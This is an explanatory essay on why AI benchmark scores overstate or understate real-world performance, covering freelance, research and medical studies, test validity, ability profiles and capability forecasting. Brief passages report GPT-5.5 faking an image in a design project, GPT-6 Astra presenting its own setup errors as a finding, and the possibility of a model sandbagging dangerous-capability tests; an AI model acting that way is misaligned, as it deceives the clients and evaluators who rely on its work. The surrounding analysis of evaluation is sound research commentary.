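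The two results are compatible because the work differs. GDPval contains more of the writing, research and office work that language models do well, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of design, video and 3D modelling. Mazeika and colleagues found that 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted files. One video was supposed to last eight minutes but lasted eight seconds, so almost any client could reject it on the stated requirements alone.

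The first results are now badly out of date:

| Date | Best system reported | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November figure from Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), which cites Anthropic. The success rate doubled about four times in 13 months. It can double only once more, to 83%, because another doubling would exceed 100%. But anyone who took the 2.5% as evidence of a lasting gap between AI and paid work was wrong within a year.

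Some of the improvement came from better support. For the July tests, Center for AI Safety researchers gave each agent a computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised the work as a demanding client would. The first agent then revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The researchers didn't run the new models in the old harness, so their results can't show how much of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from the models.

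The budget was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If Fable 5 had spent its full budget every time, each successful project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. With a success rate of 41.3% and the same cost per attempt, each success would cost about $360. The client would also have to pay someone to check which projects had succeeded.

That checking is hard to automate. The researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models. It then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the picture didn't match its 3D model. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and AI judges are weak at the same computer skills as the agents they grade.

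Even the Remote Labor Index simplifies freelance work. It includes only projects whose briefs and files contain everything needed, and leaves out those that require working in a team or talking to a client, as a logo designer might need to do to learn what the client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026) make a similar point about both the index and GDPval in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* They expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

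### Work at a research organisation

Epoch AI has tested how well models do its own work, by the standards it applies to employees. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

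A score of 65% doesn't mean the AI saved 65% of the labour. Suppose a report takes an employee ten hours. If checking the AI's draft takes two hours and repairing it takes three, the employee saves five hours. If the draft rests on a mistake that forces the employee to start again, the two hours of checking are wasted. GPT-6 Astra made this kind of mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

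The models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement or learning a style from examples. Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one. Missing information probably doesn't explain this failure, because the examples contained the unwritten rules of Epoch's style and a human designer could follow them.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work, so for this task the gap between test results and real use has nearly closed. Dropping such tasks makes sense for finding out what AI can't do yet. But if a benchmark always drops tasks AI has mastered, its scores can stay low while AI takes over more of the work.

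In November, Epoch repeated the test with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that again none met Epoch's standard for employees. Because Epoch is one small organisation with a lot of unusual research work, an accounting firm might get quite different results.

### Medical advice and diagnosis

In medicine, the gap between benchmark scores and results in real use can depend on who describes the symptoms. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. Some participants used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any source they liked.

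When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in less than 35%, which was no better than the control group. The models judged urgency correctly in 56% of cases on their own, and people using them did so in less than 44%.

Much of the loss happened in the conversation. The chatbots named a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. In roughly 30 out of 100 conversations, the chatbot did name a relevant condition, but the user failed to pick the right one from its suggestions.

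The users were only partly to blame for this. Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, but a good doctor asks about them. A model that answers a long exam question correctly may not notice what is missing from a short one. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did much better than the real participants, so a developer who tested only with simulated patients would have missed most of the problem. This trial can't show whether newer chatbots ask better questions.

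In a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its system MAI-DxO and general physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system got 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* right, while physicians with access to reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

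The physicians faced the same simulation, so the system's lead is real for that task. But a simulated case differs from a clinic in ways that probably favour the AI. Somebody has already examined the patient and written down the findings in medical language, and test results arrive without a wait. In a clinic, patients may forget symptoms or be frightened. Physicians there can also see how ill a patient looks, which they can't do with a written case.

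Journals also publish cases because they are unusual. Suppose a rare disease causes one in 1,000 cases of a common symptom, and a system suspects it in 90% of the patients who have it and 2% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, it will raise about one correct alarm and 20 false ones. A test made up of rare cases counts the correct alarms but includes few of the patients who would undergo needless tests because of false ones. The emergency cases are a better guide on this point, and the system still led by 33 points on those.

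Evidence from working clinics is more modest but encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them of possible errors. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Patients didn't report significantly better recoveries, though most people who visit such clinics get better anyway. OpenAI took part in the study, so it wasn't independent.

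At first, the clinicians ignored many of the tool's most serious warnings. After Penda had colleagues coach them and tracked how they responded, the share of visits that ended with such a warning unresolved fell from more than a third to about a fifth. The same software became more useful because the clinics changed how people used it.

The gap between benchmark scores and results in real use can be small when the work is already standardised, as in breast cancer screening. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported in 2025 on the Swedish MASAI trial, which enrolled more than 105,000 women. Radiologists who used an AI system found 29% more cancers than those who worked without it, and their reading workload was 44% lower. Technicians take the images in a standard way, so the AI gets much the same input in a hospital as in a test, and patients don't have to describe anything. Radiologists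 still made the decisions, so the trial measured the performance of radiologists and AI together rather than the AI alone.

### Which causes are limits of the system

To find out why a system does worse in use, we can supply what seems to be missing and test it again. The causes call for different experiments:

| Cause of the gap | Example | An experiment that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirements | A patch works but breaks the project's conventions | Give the agent the conventions and one round of review |
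| Missing context | An AI editor doesn't know why old code looks strange | Compare it with a skilled developer who is new to the project |
| Users who leave out facts | A patient doesn't mention a stiff neck | Give the chatbot the full facts, then test whether it asks for them |
| Stricter quality standards | A client rejects an ugly but complete advertisement | Tell the agent the standard and let it revise |
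| Slow organisations | Staff ignore correct warnings | Keep the software and change the training or procedures |

If an agent writes acceptable patches once it has the conventions, its original failure is weak evidence of poor programming ability, but if it still can't, it has a real limitation. Epoch's cluttered chart and the eight-second video both reflect real limitations, because the model had plenty of example charts and the brief for the video gave the length.

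Missing context is harder to classify. A new employee who needed to know about an undocumented decision from 2017 would find the person who made it, ask, and remember the answer next month. An agent that can't do this lacks an ability the job requires. But no single failure may look like a lack of skill, and it seems unfair to count the missing knowledge itself against the AI, because no one could have it without being told. Many of METR's signs of messiness describe situations like this.

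An AI system can also do its task well and barely improve an organisation's results. Suppose an insurance claim takes ten days, of which an employee spends one hour reading it and the rest is waiting for other departments. An AI system that reads the claim perfectly in a minute will reduce the total by less than half a percent. A study of waiting times would find almost no benefit, although the system did everything the employee used to do. We should estimate the system's ability from how well and how fast it reads claims, but we also need to know about the other delays to predict when customers will notice a difference.

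## What a test score can be taken to show

Suppose a company reads that an agent completed 80% of the tasks in a bookkeeping benchmark, and concludes that the agent could do about 80% of the company's own bookkeeping. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The test measures bookkeeping, and not some other skill that happens to raise the score.
2. The company knows which harness and budget produced the score, and can supply the same.
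3. Whatever made the test tasks easier is also present in the company's own accounts.
4. The testers got the best out of the agent.

If the harness and budget are unknown, the score can't be matched to any system the company could buy. The same agent may score higher with more time, as Claude Opus 4.8 did on *EdgeBench*. The testers' effort matters mainly when the score is low. An agent that completes 80% of the tasks in a mediocre harness can evidently do at least that well on them, but one that completes 10% might have done far better if the testers had put in more effort.

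### Whether a test measures what its name suggests

The first premise concerns *construct validity*, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 experts to review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53% gave any evidence of construct validity, and the reviewers accepted as evidence even an author's suggestion that the design better captured users' intentions. Just 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate.

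Researchers can check construct validity by comparing tests with one another. Two tests of reasoning should rank models in a similar order, and each should agree less closely with a test of knowledge. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of them in the main analysis after eight were dropped for technical reasons. Reasoning tests agreed with knowledge tests about as closely as they agreed with one another. A company that picks a model for its high reasoning score may therefore just be picking a good all-round model.

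The format of a test also matters more than it should. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared answer format was about twice as strong a predictor as a shared subject of whether two tests ranked models similarly.

Some tests seem to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a popular test of social bias, has questions like this one: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that simply reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score ranks models more as a reasoning test does than as other bias tests do. This score is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model, so a company could improve its published bias score by making the model better at reasoning.

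Safety tests often agreed poorly with each other, even when they shared a label. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so this doesn't prove that the tests are bad.

### Structure that comes with the test

A test can measure an ability well and still be a poor guide to performance in a particular workplace. *External validity* is how well a result holds for tasks, people and settings outside the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that many developers use as a benchmark. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score therefore would not predict how well it does with larger numbers.

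Someone could measure this effect by giving the model the same problems with awkward numbers, but the result would depend on the harness. The change would hardly affect an agent with a calculator, while a model without one might fail half the problems it had solved before. So we can't judge which features of a test matter in use until we know what tools the system will have when it is used.

This problem is common because benchmarks often use material that is easy to get, as about 39% of those in the review did for at least some of their tasks. Exams are especially easy to get, but they are designed to distinguish between people, who differ from one another in different ways than models do.

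### Eighteen abilities instead of one score

If a score depends so much on the choice of questions, it might be better to measure the questions first. ADeLe, a method published in *Nature* in April 2026, does this. The preprint, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), describes 18 scales of *demand*. Eleven are for mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five are for kinds of knowledge, and the other two are for how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need for it. Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or more".

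GPT-4o, a language model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, using written descriptions with three examples for each level. For example, if Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, the question of where Sally will look for it might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Five people also rated a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs (average correlation 0.86).

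To find a model's ability on one scale, the researchers run it on the questions and work out its success rate at each level. At level 3, for instance, they keep only questions that rate no higher than 3 on all the other scales, so that the failures are more likely to come from the demand they are studying. They then fit an S-shaped curve,

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*))),

where *d* is the demand, *k* is the steepness of the curve, and *a* is the ability. When the demand equals the ability, the model succeeds half the time. The 18 abilities together make up the model's *ability profile*.

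Llama-3.1-405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It correctly answered 62% of the roughly 3,800 questions used to calculate that figure. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level wouldn't change. This solves part of the problem with the invoice test, because a profile doesn't depend on how many easy questions the test includes.

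Figures above 5 are much less certain than the others. The scale has no separate levels there, and the researchers fix the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20 and giving that point half of the total weight. The collection has few very hard questions, so the estimated ability of a very strong model depends a good deal on that assumption.

Profiles may also explain why researchers disagree about whether AI can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says both sides are partly right but use tests of very different difficulty. *ADeLe*, a summary from Microsoft, which helped develop the method, adds that the same model can score above 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and below 15% on a hard one.

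The preprint separates reasoning from knowledge more successfully than Desai and colleagues could. Bigger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reason step by step did better at logic and mathematics. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks, and most benchmarks mix several demands. For example, a civil service exam that supposedly tests logical reasoning also required a good deal of knowledge and other skills.

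### How well the ratings predict new results

The researchers also used the ratings to predict which questions a model would get right. For each of 15 models, they trained a *random forest*, a program that combines many simple decision trees, on the ratings and the model's earlier results. They scored its predictions by AUROC, the chance that the program gives a higher probability of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

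| What the program had not seen in training | Average AUROC | Typical error in predicted success rates |
|---|---|---|
| The particular questions | 0.84 | 1 point |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 2 points |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 4 points |

The researchers also trained a language model to make the same predictions. It did as well as the demand ratings on familiar tasks, but its predictions got much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that different tests have in common.

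Microsoft says the method is about 88% accurate on new tasks for models like GPT-4o. The nearest figure in the preprint is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, for new questions from familiar tasks. If the 88% comes from this figure, it is neither an accuracy nor a result on new tasks. The choice of metric matters because a predictor can be accurate without distinguishing the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been 84% accurate, with an AUROC of only 0.5.

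The strongest model in the preprint was o1, which is now old. The questions were all text, and few required a model to act over many steps. No experiment changed the harness, so the results can't show whether a profile measured in one harness would predict success in another.

### Whether capability has a scale

The profile method is based on the view that a model has stable abilities, which we can estimate from many tasks and use to predict its performance on new ones. The opposing view is that a model has abilities only relative to an environment, so any single scale will mislead.

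An extreme version of the relative view is hard to maintain. If abilities didn't carry over from one environment to another, results on 19 benchmarks wouldn't help predict the twentieth, and the last AUROC in the table would be about 0.5 instead of 0.75. The fall from 0.84 to 0.75 shows that some of what the program learned did not carry over. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their collection of questions and expect better coverage to close most of the difference, but they haven't yet shown that it does.

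Critics of a general scale made a stronger argument in 2026, which is that AI capability has no good y-axis. Even if everyone agreed on the order of the models, they could still disagree about the distances between them. Suppose three models, released a year apart, solve 50%, 75% and 90% of the tasks in a benchmark:

| Measure | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Progress looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
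| Share of tasks solved | 50% | 75% | 90% | Slower in the second year |
| Logarithm of the odds (base 3) | 0 | 1 | 2 | Steady |
| Odds of success | 1 | 3 | 9 | Faster in the second year |

All three rows contain the same information. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, uses an S-shaped curve, a choice much like the one in the middle row. The convention is reasonable, but the benchmark results don't require it.

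Time horizons share this difficulty, even though an hour is the same length for everyone. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability is proportional to minutes, this one update added more capability than all of computing before it, which is hard to believe. On a logarithmic scale the increase is about 1.3 doublings, which sounds more plausible. But anyone who chooses the logarithmic scale for that reason is relying on a prior opinion about how much the models improved.

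Ability profiles partly avoid the problem, because their levels have written descriptions and don't shift when new models appear. But the step from level 1 to 2 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The successful predictions aren't evidence that the steps are equal, because a random forest uses only the order of the levels. It would predict practically the same results if someone relabelled levels 1 to 5 as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.

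For many decisions, scores need only rank models correctly. An employer who wants to know whether a model can handle a certain kind of work needs a good prediction of success, but doesn't need to know whether the model is twice as capable as last year's. Claims about speed, such as the claim that progress has accelerated, require equal differences in score to represent equal differences in capability.

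### What it means for a model to be able to do something

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". On this view, a model can keep a capability when its results change. They compare the model to a man who can tell Ming vases from forgeries and keeps that ability in dim light, although he makes more mistakes. They treat the prompt and the harness as background conditions, like the lighting, unless every evaluation uses the same ones, in which case the prompt and harness might as well be part of the model.

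This supports the idea of a stable ability, but Harding and Sharadin also limit that idea. Suppose the man has merely memorised which vases are genuine. He would fail with new vases, so he can't detect forgeries in general. But if he works in a museum that has only the vases he memorised, they think we might want to say that he has the ability there. Similarly, a model that has memorised one company's forms is useful to that company, but another company would be wrong to rely on its score.

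They also reject the idea that a model can do a task just because it reliably gets the task right under some conditions. A user could instruct a model to answer "57" to every question, then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would be right every time without doing the addition. Changing one of the numbers would reveal this, because the model would still answer "57". Changing the inputs also works as a check on a harness that may be doing the task for the model.

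Both views are consistent with these examples, so the dispute is about how far abilities carry over from one environment to another. An experimenter could measure models' profiles in a simple harness and use them to predict the same models' results in other harnesses and in unprepared workplaces. If the predictions stayed accurate, that would strongly support the stable view. If each workplace's average predicted results much better than the profiles did, buyers would be wise to test systems on site.

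### Comparing people and machines on equal terms

People depend on their surroundings too. An accountant relies on software, colleagues, years of training and a legal system that requires customers to keep their receipts. It would be unfair to call an AI system incompetent for needing support while giving the accountant credit for work that needs just as much.

Psychologists have faced a similar problem with infants and animals. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, points out that babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. In experiments, babies stared longer at objects that seemed to float than at objects resting on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating objects to fall. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees can't produce human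 speech sounds, so researchers taught one sign language, and it still failed to learn grammar.

Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines and machine limits on humans, and adapting tasks to each. For example, human eyes see sharply only in the centre, while a program may get an image that is sharp all over, so an experimenter could blur the program's image to match. A program often has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so the people compared with it should use the same list.

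These rules are mostly about image recognition, and it is harder to compare people and AI systems on equal terms at work. Both would need at least the same instructions, reference material and tools, the same chance to ask questions and revise, and graders who don't know whose work they are reading. Equal time is less obviously fair, because an AI system may finish in a minute what takes a person a day. An employer would probably do better to compare them at equal cost. A psychologist studying how two minds differ would rather put both under the same limits, even if nobody would ever work that way.

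The choice of test conditions can reverse the result. Suppose an accountant gets 97% of entries right with software and 60% without it, while an AI agent gets 92% and 85%. The accountant is better for a normal office, but the agent is better during a software failure, and the two comparisons are equally objective.

Human performance also needs to be measured accurately. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns of "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging machines against an inflated picture of human ability. METR avoided this mistake by having maintainers review human patches as well as AI ones.

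Human competence does depend on support, as the objection says, but that support still matters for predictions. Offices already have chairs, training courses and colleagues who answer questions, because people have long worked there. A qualified accountant who changes jobs will find most of the usual support in the new workplace, while an AI agent may find none of the support it needs, and somebody will have to build it. Human exam results therefore predict performance in a new workplace better than AI test scores do, partly because employers have spent generations making workplaces similar.

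### When a low score is the dangerous mistake

A company that buys software mostly has to worry about scores that are too high. Evaluators who check whether a model could help someone attack a network or make a weapon have to worry about scores that are too low, because a weak harness can make a dangerous model look harmless.

*Elicitation* is the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, the harness and the computing budget. Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench more than doubled after Anthropic fixed the test and changed the harness, which shows how far a first result can be from the best one. An underestimate on a test of research skills loses a company some publicity, but on a test of dangerous skills it might lead a developer to release a model without proper safeguards.

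Refusals also lower scores. Harding and Sharadin note that "jailbreak" prompts can get a model to answer requests it normally refuses, so a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the ability. They also observe that the required reliability depends on the ability. A bookkeeping agent that succeeds once in 50 attempts is useless, but a model that produces a working attack once in 50 may be a serious threat.

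Small tests can't rule out a threat from an attacker who can try many times. Suppose evaluators make 50 independent attempts and all fail. The true success rate could still be almost 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 attempts would be almost certain to succeed at least once. The calculation also applies only to the harness the evaluators used, and someone may build a better one after the model's release.

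Evaluators can improve the harness until further work no longer raises the score, and publish how the score changed along the way. If it was still rising when the money ran out, readers should assume that an attacker with more money would get further. A score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the model can do no better, because there may be a method nobody tried. A model might also recognise the test and do badly on purpose. It then wouldn't be "trying" in Harding and Sharadin's sense, and better tools alone wouldn't help.

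Too much help would also make the result meaningless, because if an expert writes the decisive step of an attack into the prompt, the model's success mostly reflects the expert's knowledge. Evaluators should therefore match the help to the attacker they are concerned about. They should leave out expert hints when testing what amateurs could do with the model, but should probably include them when testing what well-funded governments could do.

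The same model may thus need two scores, one from the set-up ordinary customers will have and one from the best set-up evaluators can build. Judging danger by the customers' score would underestimate it, and advertising the evaluators' score would exaggerate what customers will get.

### Better ways to report results

The easiest remedy is to disclose the harness. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang and colleagues propose a "Harness Card" that lists details such as the tools, budget, retry rules, checks on the work and points where a person must give approval. A reader could then see whether two scores come from comparable conditions. But a company could still try ten harnesses and publish only the highest score, with an accurate card for that harness.

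Putting every model in one fixed harness would prevent that, but the ranking may then depend on which harness is chosen. Zhang and colleagues tested three models on 100 programming tasks in three harnesses of increasing sophistication. GPT-5.4 came first in the simplest with 55.0%, Kimi K2.6 in the middle one with 59.0%, and GLM-5.1 in the most sophisticated with 65.5%. No winner led by more than 2.5 points, and each model had only two runs per harness, so luck may explain some of the changes. Even so, readers who saw results from only one harness would have had false confidence in its winner. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses, which doubles the number of runs.

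Results reported at several levels of help, as in the experiment with trade records, are more useful to a company because it can look up the level closest to its own. A good report would give the success rate for a single attempt and for several, with and without prepared inputs, along with the cost and the minutes of human work. Test designers would need to fix the levels in advance to keep developers from choosing the ones that suit them. Reporting more numbers also makes it easier to quote only the best in an advertisement.

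Neither remedy shows how a system will do in an environment its developers have never seen. To test this, evaluators have to keep some environments secret until the test, as Figure in effect did when it took its robot into 30 unfamiliar homes. Withholding individual questions isn't enough. In the ADeLe study, predictions looked considerably better when the new questions came from familiar benchmarks than when the whole benchmark was new.

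The number of environments then matters more than the number of tasks. If a system works well at ten companies chosen at random, the share of all companies where it would work could still be as low as 74%, again by the 95% standard. Testing at ten companies is expensive, and the environments don't stay secret for long. Once developers know what the environments contain, they will prepare for them, so evaluators would need a steady supply of new ones, which few benchmarks have the funding for.

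## Effects on forecasts of AI capability

Forecasters have to extrapolate from scores on existing tests and then judge how well the results will carry over to real work. A mistake about the task environment at either step may shift the predicted date by a few months or by many years.

### Extending a trend

Many forecasts start from time horizons, which METR estimates by fitting a curve to each model's results on more than a hundred software tasks. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so a forecaster can write

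H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D),

where H₀ is the horizon now, t is the number of months from now and D is the doubling time in months.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time D is about 3.6 months. For the horizon to grow from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year, it has to increase 50-fold, which is 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months. The simple extrapolation therefore gives year-long tasks in mid-2028.

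The doubling time is uncertain. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives an earlier METR estimate of 129 days, with a confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. That interval alone means 5.6 doublings could take from 19 to 29 months. Reviewers also judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate, so the longest horizon estimates are probably somewhat too high.

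ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined errors in the human task times. METR treats the average time of the people who finished a task as exact, although few people may have tried it. Allowing for this changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could still be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current pace, such an error equals only about four months of progress. It would be more serious if METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, since that could distort the doubling time too. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

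Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon an AI would need. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has used METR's chart to predict an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. One of the group's forecasters cut the required horizon from three years to one, which brings the predicted date forward by about six months (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded that it's unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An agent might finish year-long projects with clear specifications and still be unable to decide what to build.

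Trend forecasts have erred in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance of exceeding 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that the long-run trend had implied less than 20 hours. By November the best horizon was about 40 hours, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The AI 2027 scenario was too aggressive. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to 75%. Both forecasts were much closer than carmakers' promises about driverless cars.

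### Adding time for what benchmarks omit

A forecaster who thinks a benchmark is too easy can add time to the forecast to compensate. AI 2027 did this in 2025 with a method called "benchmarks and gaps". It estimated when agents would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks, and then added time for each difficulty that the benchmark leaves out, such as very large programs and work without ready feedback.

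Suppose agents master the benchmark in June 2026, and the forecaster allows six months for large programs, seven for missing feedback and five for everything else. The predicted date is December 2027. This method makes each allowance visible, so a critic can dispute any one of them. But the allowances are mostly guesses, and they may overlap. An agent that learned to notice its own mistakes would probably get better both at large programs and at working without feedback, so adding the two allowances would count that improvement twice.

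By August 2026, the AI Futures Project preferred a workplace measure called *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at a leading lab. The simplest version of the forecast assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. On these estimates, uplift minus one must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

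Because uplift describes real work, it already includes much of the field gap, but nobody knows its present value well. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from METR's second trial with programmers, as roughly a lower limit. Starting from 1.04 would take nearly nine doublings and push the date to spring 2030. Anthropic's staff, however, reported an average uplift of 4 in an April survey.

We have good reason to distrust such reports, because the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Lifland and colleagues reply that a steady exaggeration would leave the doubling time about right. This is a fair defence of the doubling time, but the forecast also depends on the starting point, which here shifts it by almost two years.

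### Constant and growing gaps

How much the field gap matters depends on whether it stays the same. Suppose benchmark horizons double every four months, and real work is always eight times harder, in the sense that an agent with a benchmark horizon of eight hours can manage only one hour of real work. The delay is

D × log₂(gap) = 4 × log₂ 8 = 12 months.

Real work reaches every milestone a year after the benchmark does. An eightfold gap sounds enormous, but exponential growth closes it in three doublings.

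Suppose instead that there is no gap today, but a third of past growth came from scaffolding that stops improving. Growth then slows to two thirds of its former rate, so horizons double every six months instead of every four, and five doublings take 30 months where the forecaster expected 20. Horizons on real work also double every six months if scaffolding keeps improving benchmark results but never reaches ordinary workplaces. Benchmark horizons still double every four months, so the ratio of benchmark horizons to real-work horizons doubles every twelve.

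| Doublings still needed | No gap | Constant eightfold gap | Growth slower by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 20 months | 12 months |
| 5 | 20 months | 32 months | 30 months |
| 10 | 40 months | 52 months | 60 months |

For nearby milestones, a constant gap between performance on benchmarks and in real use causes more forecast error than slower growth in real-use performance. After six doublings, the slower growth causes more error, and that error keeps increasing. A single comparison between a benchmark and real use can't distinguish the two cases, so forecasters need at least two comparisons at different dates.

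In METR's data, an agent's time horizon at 80% reliability is much shorter than its horizon at 50%, but Metavert notes that the two have grown at very similar rates. The 80% horizon therefore seems to trail the 50% horizon by a constant delay, and someone who needs 80% reliability on tasks like METR's can add that delay to the 50% trend. Performance on the messier half of METR's earlier tasks also improved about as fast as on the tidier half, though none of those tasks was as messy as a typical job.

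The novelist and technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the gap between benchmark performance and real work is huge and growing. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) compares agents' performance inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the expected horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would put real work five doublings behind benchmarks, a delay of a year and a half at the current pace. Naam thinks the delay will be much longer, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies.

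The size of Naam's gap depends heavily on the 80% threshold. If 15% of a company's requests are impossible as stated, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and if 20% are impossible, it has to succeed at all the rest. Naam acknowledges this objection. At lower reliability the gap looks smaller. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Compared with a benchmark horizon of about 40 hours, this suggests a gap of roughly a factor of 10 to 20, or a delay of 12 to 16 months if the gap is constant.

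The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from the models' general scores rather than taking them from METR's tests, and four months is a short time. The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI's researchers give agents increasingly complex work, according to the company's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026). If people hand over harder three-hour tasks as agents improve, the success rate on three-hour tasks will understate the improvement.

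The mix of tasks also affects the average success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex programming tasks involving inference (running trained models). With equal numbers of each, they would succeed 52% of the time. If checks fell to a quarter of the total, the average would drop to 38.5% with no change in the agents.

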